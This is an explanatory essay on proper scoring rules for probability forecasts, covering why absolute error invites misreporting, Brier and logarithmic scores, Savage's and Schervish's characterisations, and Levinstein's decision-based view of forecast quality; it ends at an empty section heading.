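# What makes a stated probability good, and when it pays to misreport one

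## Beliefs, reports and scores

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number between 0 and 1. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) lists weather, flood risk, renewable energy, finance, epidemics and preventive medicine among the fields where people now routinely issue such forecasts. People use these forecasts to make decisions, and may later grade them with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. Meteorologists devised the first scoring rules to check their own forecasts, and economists later adopted them to find out what people believe.

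Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7. She can announce 0.7, or she can announce 0.9 because people complain more about getting soaked than about carrying an umbrella for nothing. She can also announce 1 because her office grades her by a formula under which 1 is the better answer. Two questions are easily confused here: what makes 0.7 a better or worse probability for that day than 0.9, and whether she can gain by stating a number she does not believe. She may honestly announce 0.7 after a careless look at the charts, while a colleague who raises his number above what he believes, for the sake of his reputation, comes closer to how often it rains in such weather.

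The forecaster's *belief* is the probability p she holds, and her *report* is the probability r she states. A *misreport* is a report she knows differs from her belief. The outcome x is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not.

### What a user does with the number

The *user* is the person who bases a decision on the report. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a small-town mayor who must either hold a civic ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall. The mayor faces a *decision problem*, which is a set of actions with a loss for each action in each possible outcome. The *expected loss* of an action is the average of its losses, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes.

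When there are two actions and each is better in one of the two outcomes, a single number describes the problem. We can subtract from the losses in each outcome what the mayor would lose even with the better action, and choose the unit so that the two remaining losses add up to 1. The mayor then loses q by renting the hall on a dry day, 1 − q by using the park on a wet day, and nothing otherwise. If the chance of rain is p, the expected loss is (1 − p)q from renting the hall and p(1 − q) from using the park. The first minus the second is q − p, so renting is better exactly when p exceeds q. We call q the mayor's *threshold*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use the older name, the cost–loss ratio.

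A misreport harms a user only if the forecaster's belief and report fall on opposite sides of the user's threshold. If a forecaster believes 0.7 but says 0.9, a mayor with a threshold of 0.4 rents the hall, as she would have on hearing 0.7. A mayor with a threshold of 0.8 also rents the hall, but would have used the park on hearing 0.7. By the forecaster's own belief, the exaggeration raises this second mayor's expected loss by 0.10, from 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

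### Checking reports against frequencies

We can learn little about how good a forecaster is from one rain forecast and one day's weather. Over many days, an obvious test is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days she gives a 0.3 chance of rain, on 70% of the days she gives 0.7, and so on for every other probability she uses.

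In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the United States Weather Bureau, compared 85 rain forecasts with what happened. It rained in 7% of the cases with a forecast below 0.2, and in only half of those with a forecast of 0.8 or more. Rain became more frequent as the forecasts rose, so the numbers carried information, but most of them were too high. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale.

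However, a calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is calibrated but tells nobody which days will be wet. Gneiting and Raftery therefore describe the aim of forecasting as maximizing *sharpness*, the concentration of the forecasts, while maintaining calibration. For a yes-or-no event, sharper reports are closer to 0 or 1. Brier had made much the same point when he wrote that the most useful forecasts generally fall in the extreme classes. A scoring rule has to combine calibration and sharpness in one number and give the forecaster no reason to fake either.

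### A natural rule that makes misreporting pay

From here on, a scoring rule is a loss, so lower is better, except where the text calls it a payment. The simplest candidate is the *absolute-error rule*, which is the distance between report and outcome, |r − x|. A forecaster who reports a 0.7 chance of rain loses 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it stays dry.

Now put the forecaster with a belief of 0.7 under it. If she reports r, she expects to lose

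0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r = 0.7 − 0.4r.

The expression falls as r rises, so her best report is 1. Her expected loss is 0.42 if she reports honestly and 0.30 if she falsely claims certainty. For a general belief p, the expected loss is p + (1 − 2p)r. This is a straight line in r, so its lowest point is at one end, unless p is exactly one half, in which case the line is flat and every report does equally well. Brehmer and Gneiting give the resulting policy, which is to report 1 if the belief is at least one half and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who thinks rain barely more likely than not and one who is almost sure of it will both report 1, so the mayor with a threshold of 0.8 can't tell them apart.

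This mistake is realistic. Brehmer and Gneiting note that the absolute-error rule corresponds to the mean absolute error, a performance measure in machine learning. Gneiting and Raftery describe a related rule for continuous quantities such as temperature, the linear score, which equals the probability density the forecaster placed on the value that occurred. A forecaster whose belief is a bell curve can expect a higher linear score if she instead reports a narrow uniform distribution around the curve's centre, despite the rule's intuitive appeal.

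### Two rules under which honesty is best

Squaring the distance cures the problem. For a yes-or-no event the *Brier score* is (r − x)². With belief p and report r the expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to r is −2p(1 − r) + 2(1 − p)r, which simplifies to 2(r − p). This is negative when the report is below the belief, zero at r = p, and positive when the report is above the belief, so the honest report is the unique minimum. Expanding the expected loss gives the same result, since it equals p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The forecaster's report affects only the second term, because p(1 − p) reflects how uncertain she is about the rain.

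The *logarithmic score* is −log r if the event occurs and −log(1 − r) if it does not. The expected loss is −p log r − (1 − p) log(1 − r), and its derivative is (r − p)/(r(1 − r)), which again changes sign only at r = p. The loss has no upper limit, and a forecaster who reports a probability of 1 for rain suffers an infinite loss if the day is dry.

The table gives the expected losses of a forecaster who believes 0.7, with natural logarithms.

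| Report | Absolute error | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.765 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

A scoring rule is *proper* if, whatever the forecaster believes, the honest report minimises expected loss. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a higher expected loss. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, write the loss from reporting r as g₁(r) when the event occurs and g₀(r) when it does not. The rule is then proper if, for every belief p from 0 to 1, r = p minimises p·g₁(r) + (1 − p)·g₀(r). The Brier and logarithmic scores are strictly proper.

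The difference between proper and strictly proper scoring rules matters in practice because a rule that is only proper can leave a forecaster with no reason to report her exact belief. For example, a rule might give her a loss of 1 if the outcome she called less likely happens, and 0 otherwise. This rule is proper because she cannot lower her expected loss by misreporting her belief. But if she believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.51 or 0.99 gives her the same expected loss of 0.3 as reporting 0.7.

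Brier's paper includes a small example that shows how his score works with observed weather in place of beliefs. Over ten forecasts it rained three times. Brier added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles every score, so his scale runs from 0 to 2; the figures here are half of his. The ten actual forecasts averaged just under 0.10. A constant forecast of 0.3 would have averaged 0.21, and a constant 0.2 would have averaged 0.22. Those two averages differ by (0.3 − 0.2)², the same squared distance as in the formula for the expected loss, with the observed frequency in place of the belief. The actual forecasts beat both because they were generally higher on wet days than on dry ones. A forecaster with no skill does best under Brier's score to state the long-run frequency, whereas under the absolute-error rule she would have done best to say "no rain" ten times.

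### From Brier to Savage

Brier wanted to stop what he called "hedging" or "playing the system". Forecasters, he wrote, often find it easier to work out how a forecast will affect their score than to analyse the weather. His argument covered less than the modern definition. He derived the best constant forecast over a series of days and left the general case to the reader's experience with the score. I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy, better known for the programming language Lisp, with the first clear statement of propriety in 1956. Gneiting and Raftery believe the word "proper" comes from a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy. The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti reached the quadratic rule from his work on betting. He had defined a person's probabilities as the prices at which that person would either buy or sell a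 bet, with an opponent choosing the side and the size. As Schervish and colleagues recount, he came to worry that people would let the opponent's opinions influence their prices. A squared-error penalty needs no opponent, and de Finetti later said that he had "invented" the rule that others knew by Brier's name. The American statistician Leonard Savage drew on at least ten years of discussion with de Finetti for his 1971 paper on eliciting probabilities. It appeared a few weeks after Savage's death, according to the Japanese commentary *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (Sono, 2006). McCarthy and Savage described all the proper rules for events with finitely many outcomes. *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2007), the journal version of Gneiting and Raftery's paper, extended the description to outcomes of any kind. Forecasting sites now use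 these rules. Good Judgment Open grades its members by the Brier score and Metaculus by the logarithmic score, as Waghmare and Ziegel report.

### Every proper rule is a curve with its tangents

Savage's result is easiest to see with payments, where higher is better. Turning a loss into a payment by flipping its sign doesn't change the forecaster's best report, and neither does multiplying by a positive constant or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome. In this example, the forecaster receives 1 − (r − x)², which is 1 minus her Brier score.

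On a graph with the belief p on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and the expected payment on the vertical axis, each report is a straight line. The line's height at any p is the payment a forecaster with that belief expects for that report, so its height at the left edge is the payment on a dry day and its height at the right edge is the payment on a wet day. The line for a report of 0.7 rises from 0.51 to 0.91, and the line for 0.9 rises more steeply, from 0.19 to 0.99. All the lines lie on or below a shallow, bowl-shaped curve, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), and each line touches the curve at one point, where p equals the report.

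That is the whole theorem for a yes-or-no event: a proper payment rule is the set of tangent lines to a convex curve. In the notation of Gneiting and Raftery, a rule (leaving aside some infinite payments) is proper exactly when a convex function G exists such that a report r earns

G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) if the event occurs, and
G(r) − rG′(r) if it does not.

These are the heights of the tangent at r above the right and left edges. A convex curve lies on or above all its tangents, so at belief p no line is higher than the tangent at p, and honesty is best. Conversely, suppose the rule is proper, and consider the curve formed by the height of the highest line at each p. This curve is convex, as it is for any collection of straight lines. Because honesty is best, the line for report p touches the curve at p and lies on or below it everywhere else, so it is a tangent. (Where the curve has a kink,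 several lines fit beneath it at that point, and any of them will do.) If the curve has no straight stretch, each tangent touches it only once and the rule is strictly proper.

The graph also shows the problem with the absolute-error rule, which pays 1 − |r − x|. The expected payment for a report r is a straight line that runs from 1 − r at belief 0 to r at belief 1, and all these lines cross at belief one half. The highest line is the one for report 1 when the belief is above one half, and the one for report 0 when it is below. An honest report therefore earns the highest expected payment only when the belief is 0, one half or 1.

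The vertical gap at p between the curve and the tangent at r is the *cost of misreporting*, the expected score that the forecaster gives up by reporting r when she believes p. With the Brier payment, the forecaster who believes 0.7 expects 0.79 if she is honest. The line for 0.9 stands at 0.75 above 0.7, so the exaggeration costs her 0.04, and in general the cost is (p − r)². For the logarithmic score it is

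p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r)),

which information theorists know as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. That cost is lopsided. A report of 0.9 from someone who believes 0.7 costs 0.154, and a report of 0.7 from someone who believes 0.9 costs 0.116. Savage showed that if the cost is to be the same in both directions, it has to be a multiple of (p − r)².

The same report is best under every strictly proper scoring rule, but the rules penalize other reports differently, which matters when forecasters are imperfect. Suppose that it rains on 70% of a long run of similar days. On the Brier score, a forecaster who always says 0.88 beats one who always says 0.5, with average losses 0.032 and 0.040 higher than that of always saying 0.7. On the logarithmic score the order reverses, with excess losses of 0.115 and 0.082. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that no amount of data removes such reversals,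 and that the choice of rule should depend on the application, for instance the decisions that users will base on the reports.

The more a misreport worsens a forecaster's expected score, the stronger the incentive the scoring rule gives her to report her belief. A smooth curve and its tangent almost coincide near the point of contact, so a small misreport worsens her expected score only slightly. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.8 with a belief of 0.7 worsens it by 0.01, so she does better to report 0.8 if the higher number gains her something else worth more than 0.01 on the scale of the score.

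## The view that a probability is as good as the decisions it supports

The Brier and logarithmic scores depend only on the report and the outcome, not on how anyone uses the forecast. A forecaster could fairly ask why her office cares about squared distance at all. One answer starts from the idea that a report is good to the extent that the people who act on it lose little. If the mayor rents the banquet hall for her ceremony because of the forecast and the day turns out dry, she has lost the money she spent on the hall, and that loss can serve as the forecaster's grade.

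Levinstein (2017) makes the philosophical case for this view in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*. He assumes that all value is ultimately practical, so a belief matters only through what its holder does with it. This assumption helps explain why a scoring rule should be proper and which proper rule to use. If the aim is simply to be close to the truth, the reason to require a proper rule is unclear, since absolute error is not proper but also measures closeness, arguably more naturally. There are also infinitely many proper rules to choose from. Levinstein argues that propriety follows from the way sensible people make decisions, and that the right rule for a person depends on which decisions she expects to face.

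### From a payoff table to a score

Levinstein's user, Alice, has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Her payoffs are as follows.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | −1 | −2 |
| No umbrella | −4 | 0 |

If rain has probability p, she expects −p − 2(1 − p) = p − 2 with the umbrella and −4p without it. The umbrella is better when p − 2 exceeds −4p, that is, when p is above 2/5.

We can put the problem in the form used for the mayor by flipping the signs, so that the payoffs become losses. Alice loses at least 1 on a wet day whatever she does, so we subtract 1 from both wet-day losses. That leaves a loss of 3 for getting caught without the umbrella and a loss of 2 for carrying it on a dry day. Dividing both by their sum, 5, gives 3/5 and 2/5, which are the normalised losses for a threshold of 2/5. The 5 measures how much Alice can lose by choosing wrongly. It doesn't affect what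 she should do, but it will matter when we add up several decisions.

Now let Alice act on a forecaster's report r. She loses

3/5 if it rains and r was at most 2/5,
2/5 if it stays dry and r was above 2/5,

and nothing otherwise. Her loss depends only on the report and the outcome, so it is a scoring rule. Plotted against r, it is flat apart from a single step at 2/5. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects Alice to lose 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 after any report above the step, and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 after any report below it. The rule is therefore proper, at least for this belief, and the same comparison works for any other. But it grades 0.41 and 0.99 alike, and 0.39 and 0.41 differently. That would be absurd as a measure of distance from the truth. As a record of what the report did for Alice that morning, it is complete.

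### Averaging over thresholds

Alice often won't know in advance which decision she will face. In one of Levinstein's examples, a bookmaker will offer her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she hasn't heard yet. She should buy if the probability of rain is above the price in dollars, so the price is her threshold. Until she hears it, she has only a probability distribution over it.

Let m(q) be the weight on threshold q. For Alice, it is the probability density of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the average amount at risk in such decisions (the 5 in the umbrella problem). For a public forecaster, we can read it as the number of her users with thresholds near q, multiplied by the amount each has at risk.

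Suppose the forecaster reports r and it rains. The users who regret their choice are those with thresholds of r or more, because they took no precautions, and each loses 1 − q. If it stays dry, the users with thresholds below r took precautions for nothing, and each loses q. Adding up the losses gives

g₁(r) = ∫ (1 − q) m(q) dq, taken from r to 1, if it rains, and
g₀(r) = ∫ q m(q) dq, taken from 0 to r, if it does not.

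By *Schervish's theorem*, these two integrals give a proper scoring rule for every non-negative weight m, and a strictly proper one if m is positive almost everywhere. Conversely, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event comes from some weighting of thresholds, up to amounts that depend only on the outcome. (For a weight concentrated on a few thresholds, sums replace the integrals.) So anyone who picks a proper scoring rule also picks, knowingly or not, how much weight to give decision-makers with different thresholds.

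In *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, Schervish (1989) set out to compare forecasters after a finite number of forecasts, and proved that his method covers all proper scoring rules and all simple two-action problems. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) traces the representation back to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) loosely compares it to the Fourier transform, which builds complicated signals out of simple waves. Here the simple pieces are step-shaped losses like Alice's.

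In the picture of a curve with its tangents, the theorem's weight m(q) is the second derivative of the payment curve at q. The Brier curve 1 − p(1 − p) has second derivative 2 everywhere. For a single user like Alice, the curve is two straight lines that meet in a kink at 2/5. A user with a third useful action, such as staying at home when rain is nearly certain, has a curve with two kinks, and her loss is the sum of two step-shaped losses.

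It also explains where the cost of misreporting comes from. If the belief is p and the report is some higher number r, the only users who act differently are those with thresholds between p and r, and by the forecaster's belief each of them loses an extra q − p. The cost of misreporting is the weighted total,

∫ (q − p) m(q) dq, taken from p to r.

For a belief of 0.7, a report of 0.9 and a constant weight of 2, this comes to 0.04, the Brier penalty found earlier. A small misreport changes the actions of few users, and those users lose little because they were close to indifferent. The total loss is the number of users affected times their average loss, so it is small on both counts.

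### Which users the common rules suit

The weight m(q) = 2 gives the Brier score. The loss on a wet day is 2∫(1 − q) dq from r to 1, which is (1 − r)², and the loss on a dry day is 2∫q dq from 0 to r, which is r². The weight m(q) = 1/(q(1 − q)) gives the logarithmic score. On a wet day the factor 1 − q cancels and leaves ∫dq/q from r to 1, which is −log r. On a dry day the factor q cancels and the loss is −log(1 − r). Levinstein adds a third common rule, the *spherical score*, whose weight is 1/(2q² − 2q + 1)^(3/2).

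| Rule | Weight at q = 0.5 | At q = 0.1 | At q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Logarithmic | 4 | 11.1 | 101 |
| Spherical | 2.83 | 1.35 | 1.03 |

The Brier score suits a user who has no idea what threshold she will face and has equal stakes at every threshold. Levinstein's example is a ticket that pays $2 if the event occurs, offered at a price drawn uniformly between $0 and $2. The logarithmic score suits people whose decisions depend on very small or very large probabilities, such as buyers of insurance against rare disasters. The spherical score suits people who mostly need to guess which outcome is more likely. Levinstein thinks the spherical score is a good approximation for his own decisions about rain, since whether he takes an umbrella, plans a picnic or buys baseball tickets depends on whether the probability is above or below about one half.

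None of the three fits a real person exactly. Levinstein considers the chance that his house burns down in the next year. The difference between 0.01 and 0.0001 matters a great deal to him, because at 0.01 he would pay quite a bit for insurance, so in that range his losses behave like the logarithmic score. But he would make the same choices whether the chance was one in a million or one in ten million, while the logarithmic score still differs between them. The economist Reinhard Selten objected to this feature. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) quotes him as saying that the rule treats a mistaken report of zero as "an unforgivable sin", a value judgment he found unacceptable.

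The weights also explain why, in the earlier example with rain on 70% of days, a constant report of 0.88 beat 0.5 on the Brier score but not on the logarithmic score. The report of 0.88 misleads users with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.88, and the report of 0.5 misleads those with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7. The logarithmic weight is about 4 to 5 in the lower band but rises above 9 in the upper one. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) includes a numerical check of the connection over a series of betting rounds. The gap between a forecaster's losses and an ideal forecaster's, added up over all thresholds with the logarithmic weight, matched the gap in their logarithmic scores to four decimal places.

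Measures at the other extreme put all the weight on one threshold. The most common is accuracy, the share of cases in which the more likely outcome occurred, which corresponds to a single user with a threshold of one half. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences by how they evaluated yes-or-no predictions. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three, with a share of more than half, while fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score and fewer than 5% the logarithmic score. A threshold of one half means that both kinds of error are equally bad. In prostate cancer screening, a missed cancer, which can kill, would count the same as an unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction, a trade-off that few researchers who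 report accuracy would defend.

### Why a forecaster who shares the user's losses should be honest

So far the user's loss has only served to grade reports. If the forecaster cares about that loss, it also gives her a reason to be honest. A user makes *sensible use* of a report if he takes it as the probability of the event and picks the action that minimizes his expected loss. He may have any number of actions. L(a, x) is his loss from action a when the outcome is x, and a(r) is the action he picks on hearing r.

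A forecaster who believes p and reports r expects the user to lose

p·L(a(r), 1) + (1 − p)·L(a(r), 0).

Any report r leads the user to take one of his available actions, a(r). By the definition of sensible use, no available action has a lower expected loss at probability p than a(p), which the user takes when he hears p. So no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one. The user's loss after a sensible response, L(a(r), x), is therefore a proper scoring rule, and a forecaster who shares that loss cannot expect to gain by misreporting.

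The proof is short because a misreport can only move the user to an action he would have chosen under some other probability, and the honest report already gets the forecaster the best action for the probability she believes. This result is the best argument for insisting on proper rules. The absolute-error rule is improper, so it cannot match the loss of any sensible user, whatever his actions and losses. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) uses the same connection in the other direction, analysing general decision problems with the mathematics of prediction problems.

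The result extends to many users at once. Given the forecaster's belief, the honest report minimises each sensible user's expected loss, so it also minimises any weighted sum of those losses. A civil servant who cares ten times as much about farmers as about commuters still has no reason to distort her forecast for the farmers' sake.

With one threshold, however, the honest report is only tied for best. If Alice is the only user, a forecaster who believes 0.7 does equally well with any report above 2/5. The same is true of any finite number of thresholds, because they divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals within which every report has the same effect. The honest report is the only best one when thresholds in every part of the range get some weight. Levinstein points out that this condition is easy to meet, because anyone who sees even a remote chance of facing each possible threshold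 will use a strictly proper rule.

But if other thresholds are unlikely, the incentive to report honestly is weak. Suppose the forecaster gives a 99% chance to Alice's threshold of 2/5 and spreads the remaining 1% evenly from 0 to 1. If she believes the chance of rain is 0.7, reporting 0.9 raises the expected normalised loss by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. Honesty is therefore strictly better for her, unless avoiding a listener's complaint about getting wet is worth more than 0.0002 to her.

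The proof uses three assumptions, and each can fail. One is that the forecaster shares the user's losses, or at least prefers the same action at every probability. Suppose the mayor would rent the hall only if the probability of rain were above 0.6, while the forecaster, who will be blamed if the ceremony is soaked, would rent it at anything above 0.3. If the forecaster believes 0.5 and says so, the mayor uses the park. If he says 0.7, she rents the hall. Given his belief of 0.5, the misreport lowers his expected loss from 0.35 to 0.15 and raises hers from 0.20 to 0.30.

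The user also has to use the report sensibly. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) states that Schervish's result holds if users set their thresholds optimally for their losses. If the mayor's losses imply a threshold of 0.4 but she rents the hall only on a report above 0.6, a well-meaning forecaster who believes 0.5 serves her better by exaggerating the probability to above 0.6.

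The report must also not affect the event. The proof compares every report at the same p, which makes no sense if reporting changes p. Levinstein explicitly rules this out, with the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads does not depend on what you believe about it. He also assumes that the user's action does not affect the event, which excludes cases like bribing your boss to improve your chance of a promotion. Finally, he sets aside any pleasure or pain from the belief itself, such as the comfort of thinking that your colleagues like you.

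### Two forecasters with the same score

When quality is judged by use, two forecasters can tie on a standard score and still differ greatly in value to particular people. Suppose days come in three equally common kinds, with rain probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Forecaster A can recognise only the first kind, so she says 0.1 on those days and 0.7 on all others. Forecaster B can recognise only the last kind, so he says 0.9 on those days and 0.3 on all others.

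Both are calibrated, because it rains on 70% of A's other days and on 30% of B's. Both have an average Brier score of 0.17. A's score averages 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 on a third of the days and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on the other two thirds. The calculation for B is the same with rain and no rain swapped.

If a user with a threshold of 0.2, for whom precautions are cheap, listens to A, she takes them on every day except the first kind. If she listens to B, she takes them every day, because his lowest report is 0.3. A user with a threshold of 0.8 never takes precautions if he listens to A, whose highest report is 0.7. If he listens to B, he takes them only on the last kind of day. Their expected normalised losses on each kind of day are as follows.

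| User and forecaster | Rain 0.1 | Rain 0.5 | Rain 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.2, with A | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.067 |
| Threshold 0.2, with B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.100 |
| Threshold 0.8, with A | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.100 |
| Threshold 0.8, with B | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.067 |

The first user loses 50% more with B than with A, and for the second user it is the other way round. Users with thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5 do better with A, those with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9 do better with B, and everyone else does equally well with either. The Brier score averages over all these users, so the differences cancel and A and B tie. They also tie on the logarithmic score, because its weighting of thresholds is symmetric around 0.5.

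A scoring rule that gives more weight to low thresholds breaks the tie. With m(q) = 4(1 − q), which has the same total weight as the Brier score, A scores 0.159 and B scores 0.181. This rule is also strictly proper, so forecasters still get their best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they believe.

Real forecasts show the same pattern. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared one-day-ahead forecasts of solar flares for 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But its logarithmic score was infinitely bad, because at least one of its forecasts gave zero probability to what then happened, while Dublin scored 0.587. Dimitriadis and colleagues also plotted each forecaster's average loss against the user's threshold, a graph known as a *Murphy curve* after the meteorologist Allan Murphy. The Dublin forecasts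 were better for thresholds up to about 0.30, which suits an operator who shuts equipment down at the slightest risk. The Korean ones were better for thresholds above 0.50, which suits an operator who waits until a flare is likely.

The choice of rule also affects what a forecaster should try to find out. In another of Levinstein's examples, Alice gives her baseball team an even chance of winning and can make one of two enquiries. She can learn who is pitching, which will move her belief to 0.75 or 0.25, or she can take a 20% chance of learning the result itself and otherwise learn nothing. Her expected Brier score is 0.1875 after the first enquiry and 0.2 after the second, so by that rule she should ask about the pitcher. Her expected logarithmic score is about 0.56 after the first and 0.55 after the second, so by that rule she should take the chance of learning the result. The rules disagree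 because the logarithmic score gives more weight to people whose thresholds are near 0 or 1. Someone with a threshold of 0.1, for example, would act at 0.25, at 0.5 and at 0.75, so news of the pitcher is worthless to her, but learning for certain that the team had lost would save her money.

### Consistency, quality and value

*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three things that people mean by a good forecast. *Consistency* is the agreement between the forecaster's judgment and her forecast, so a misreport is a failure of consistency. *Quality* is the agreement between the forecasts and what happened. *Value* is the benefit that decision makers get from using the forecasts.

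Consistency, quality and value do not always occur together. A careless forecaster who says what she thinks is consistent, but her forecasts lack quality, and even good forecasts may have no value if nobody receives them in time. Still, Murphy showed by example that the level of consistency directly affects both quality and value. On the pragmatic view, this is because an honest report is the best one for every sensible user at the same time, judged by the forecaster's own beliefs.

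Murphy, as Brown quotes him in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, regarded the widespread habit of leaving uncertainty out of forecasts as an extreme form of inconsistency, and thought it generally did the most damage to their quality and value. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 but says only that it will rain has in effect reported 1, and she misleads every user whose threshold for acting is between 0.7 and 1.

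The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) provides some evidence on the size of this loss. It runs both a single high-resolution forecast and an ensemble of many forecasts whose spread gives probabilities. In its comparison, the ensemble was more valuable to users at every threshold. The single forecast had no value for users with very low or very high thresholds, who would have done at least as well with long-run frequencies. Suppose, for example, that it still rains on 5% of the days for which the single forecast is dry. A user with a threshold of 0.02 should take precautions even on those days, so the forecast never changes what she does. Attaching a spread of past errors to the single forecast raised its value, though the ensemble remained more valuable in the medium range.

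Murphy noted that the relationship between a forecast's quality and its value is nonlinear, and that value may even fall as quality rises unless one treats quality as having several dimensions. For example, suppose forecaster B learns to split his last kind of day into days when rain is certain and days when its probability is 0.8, and reports those probabilities. His average Brier score falls from 0.170 to 0.167, which is better than A's. The user with a threshold of 0.2 gains nothing, because she already took precautions on all of those days. If she switches from A to B because B has the better score, her expected loss rises from 0.067 to 0.100.

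### What if nobody knows the thresholds?

The obvious objection is that forecasters rarely know who their users are or what those users stand to lose. A weather service, for example, cannot survey everyone who looks at its website. Levinstein's account works best for a single person assessing her own beliefs, with at least a rough idea of the choices ahead of her. Even then, he admits that her actual expectations are much messier than any of the standard weights.

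One response is to use the Brier score, which treats all thresholds equally, though that is a bad assumption in some settings. Flores and colleagues recount a 2017 objection by Assel and colleagues to its use in medicine. For a decision such as whether to biopsy a lymph node, only a narrow range of thresholds is plausible, and the Brier score puts most of its weight on trade-offs that no clinician would accept.

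Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over the plausible thresholds, say from 5% to 20%. In Schervish's integrals, this means a constant weight inside the interval and zero outside. The resulting rule scores a report below 5% as if it were 5% and a report above 20% as if it were 20%. This is sensible for choosing between two risk models for a clinic that knows roughly what its thresholds are. It is less attractive as a way to pay a forecaster, because a forecaster who believes 0.3 gets the same score for reporting 0.9, and a surgeon who later relies on the 0.9 for a different decision could choose wrongly. Leaving a little weight on every threshold would make the honest report the only best one again, though with the faint incentives described above.

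People who choose the weights can also misjudge the weights' effect. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) deals with AI agents that report their own chance of completing a task, where false confidence can delay a human from taking over. It uses weights proportional to powers of q and 1 − q, and recommends putting more weight on low thresholds to emphasise overconfident reports of success. Schervish's integrals suggest that this has the opposite effect, at least for confident reports. One of the paper's examples has a weight proportional to q(1 − q)³. Scaled to a total weight of 1, this rule gives an agent a penalty of 1/3 for reporting certain success and failing, and 2/3 for reporting certain failure and succeeding. Half the Brier score, which has the same total weight, gives a penalty of 1/2 in either case. A low threshold represents a user who loses little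 by wrongly trusting the agent, so a designer who fears false confidence should put the weight on high thresholds.

If one forecaster's Murphy curve lies below another's at every threshold, her forecasts are better for every user and under every proper scoring rule. In the solar-flare comparison, the forecasts of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration were better than the Korean ones in this sense. Levinstein gives a simpler case. Suppose Alice trusts both Bob and Carol completely, and knows that Bob will say 0.4 or 0.6 while Carol will say 0.2 or 0.8. Then Alice should expect to do better with Carol under any strictly proper rule. When the curves cross, as they did for the Dublin and Korean forecasts, someone has to decide whose losses count for more, unless the forecaster can offer a guarantee that covers every user.

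The cost–loss model has limits even for a user who is willing to be surveyed. Richardson's *Predictability and Economic Value* notes that the model requires the consequences of an action to be expressible as numbers and the user to care only about long-run average expense. A farmer whom one bad season would bankrupt does not meet the second condition. Richardson therefore replaces money with utility, a measure of how much each outcome matters to the person, and derives the threshold from utilities in the same way. This accounts for the farmer's fear of ruin, but we then have to learn even more about him to judge how good his forecast was.

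The choice of what to forecast is also somewhat arbitrary. Levinstein's Alice wants her umbrella if it rains, but on reflection she would leave it at home in very light rain. Her decision then depends on the probability of rain heavier than that, so a forecaster graded on rain of any kind is estimating the probability of a slightly different event. Levinstein has no general rule for how finely to divide the possibilities, though he leans toward the finest division that the person can manage.

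Those who value accuracy for its own sake will object to the starting point. Levinstein observes that we are much more likely to have to act on whether it will rain than on whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd, so a belief about rain counts for far more in a person's overall score. If no decision will ever depend on the sand, the belief about it has zero weight at every threshold, and reporting 0.5 is no better than reporting 0.99.

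## The view that accuracy counts whatever the use

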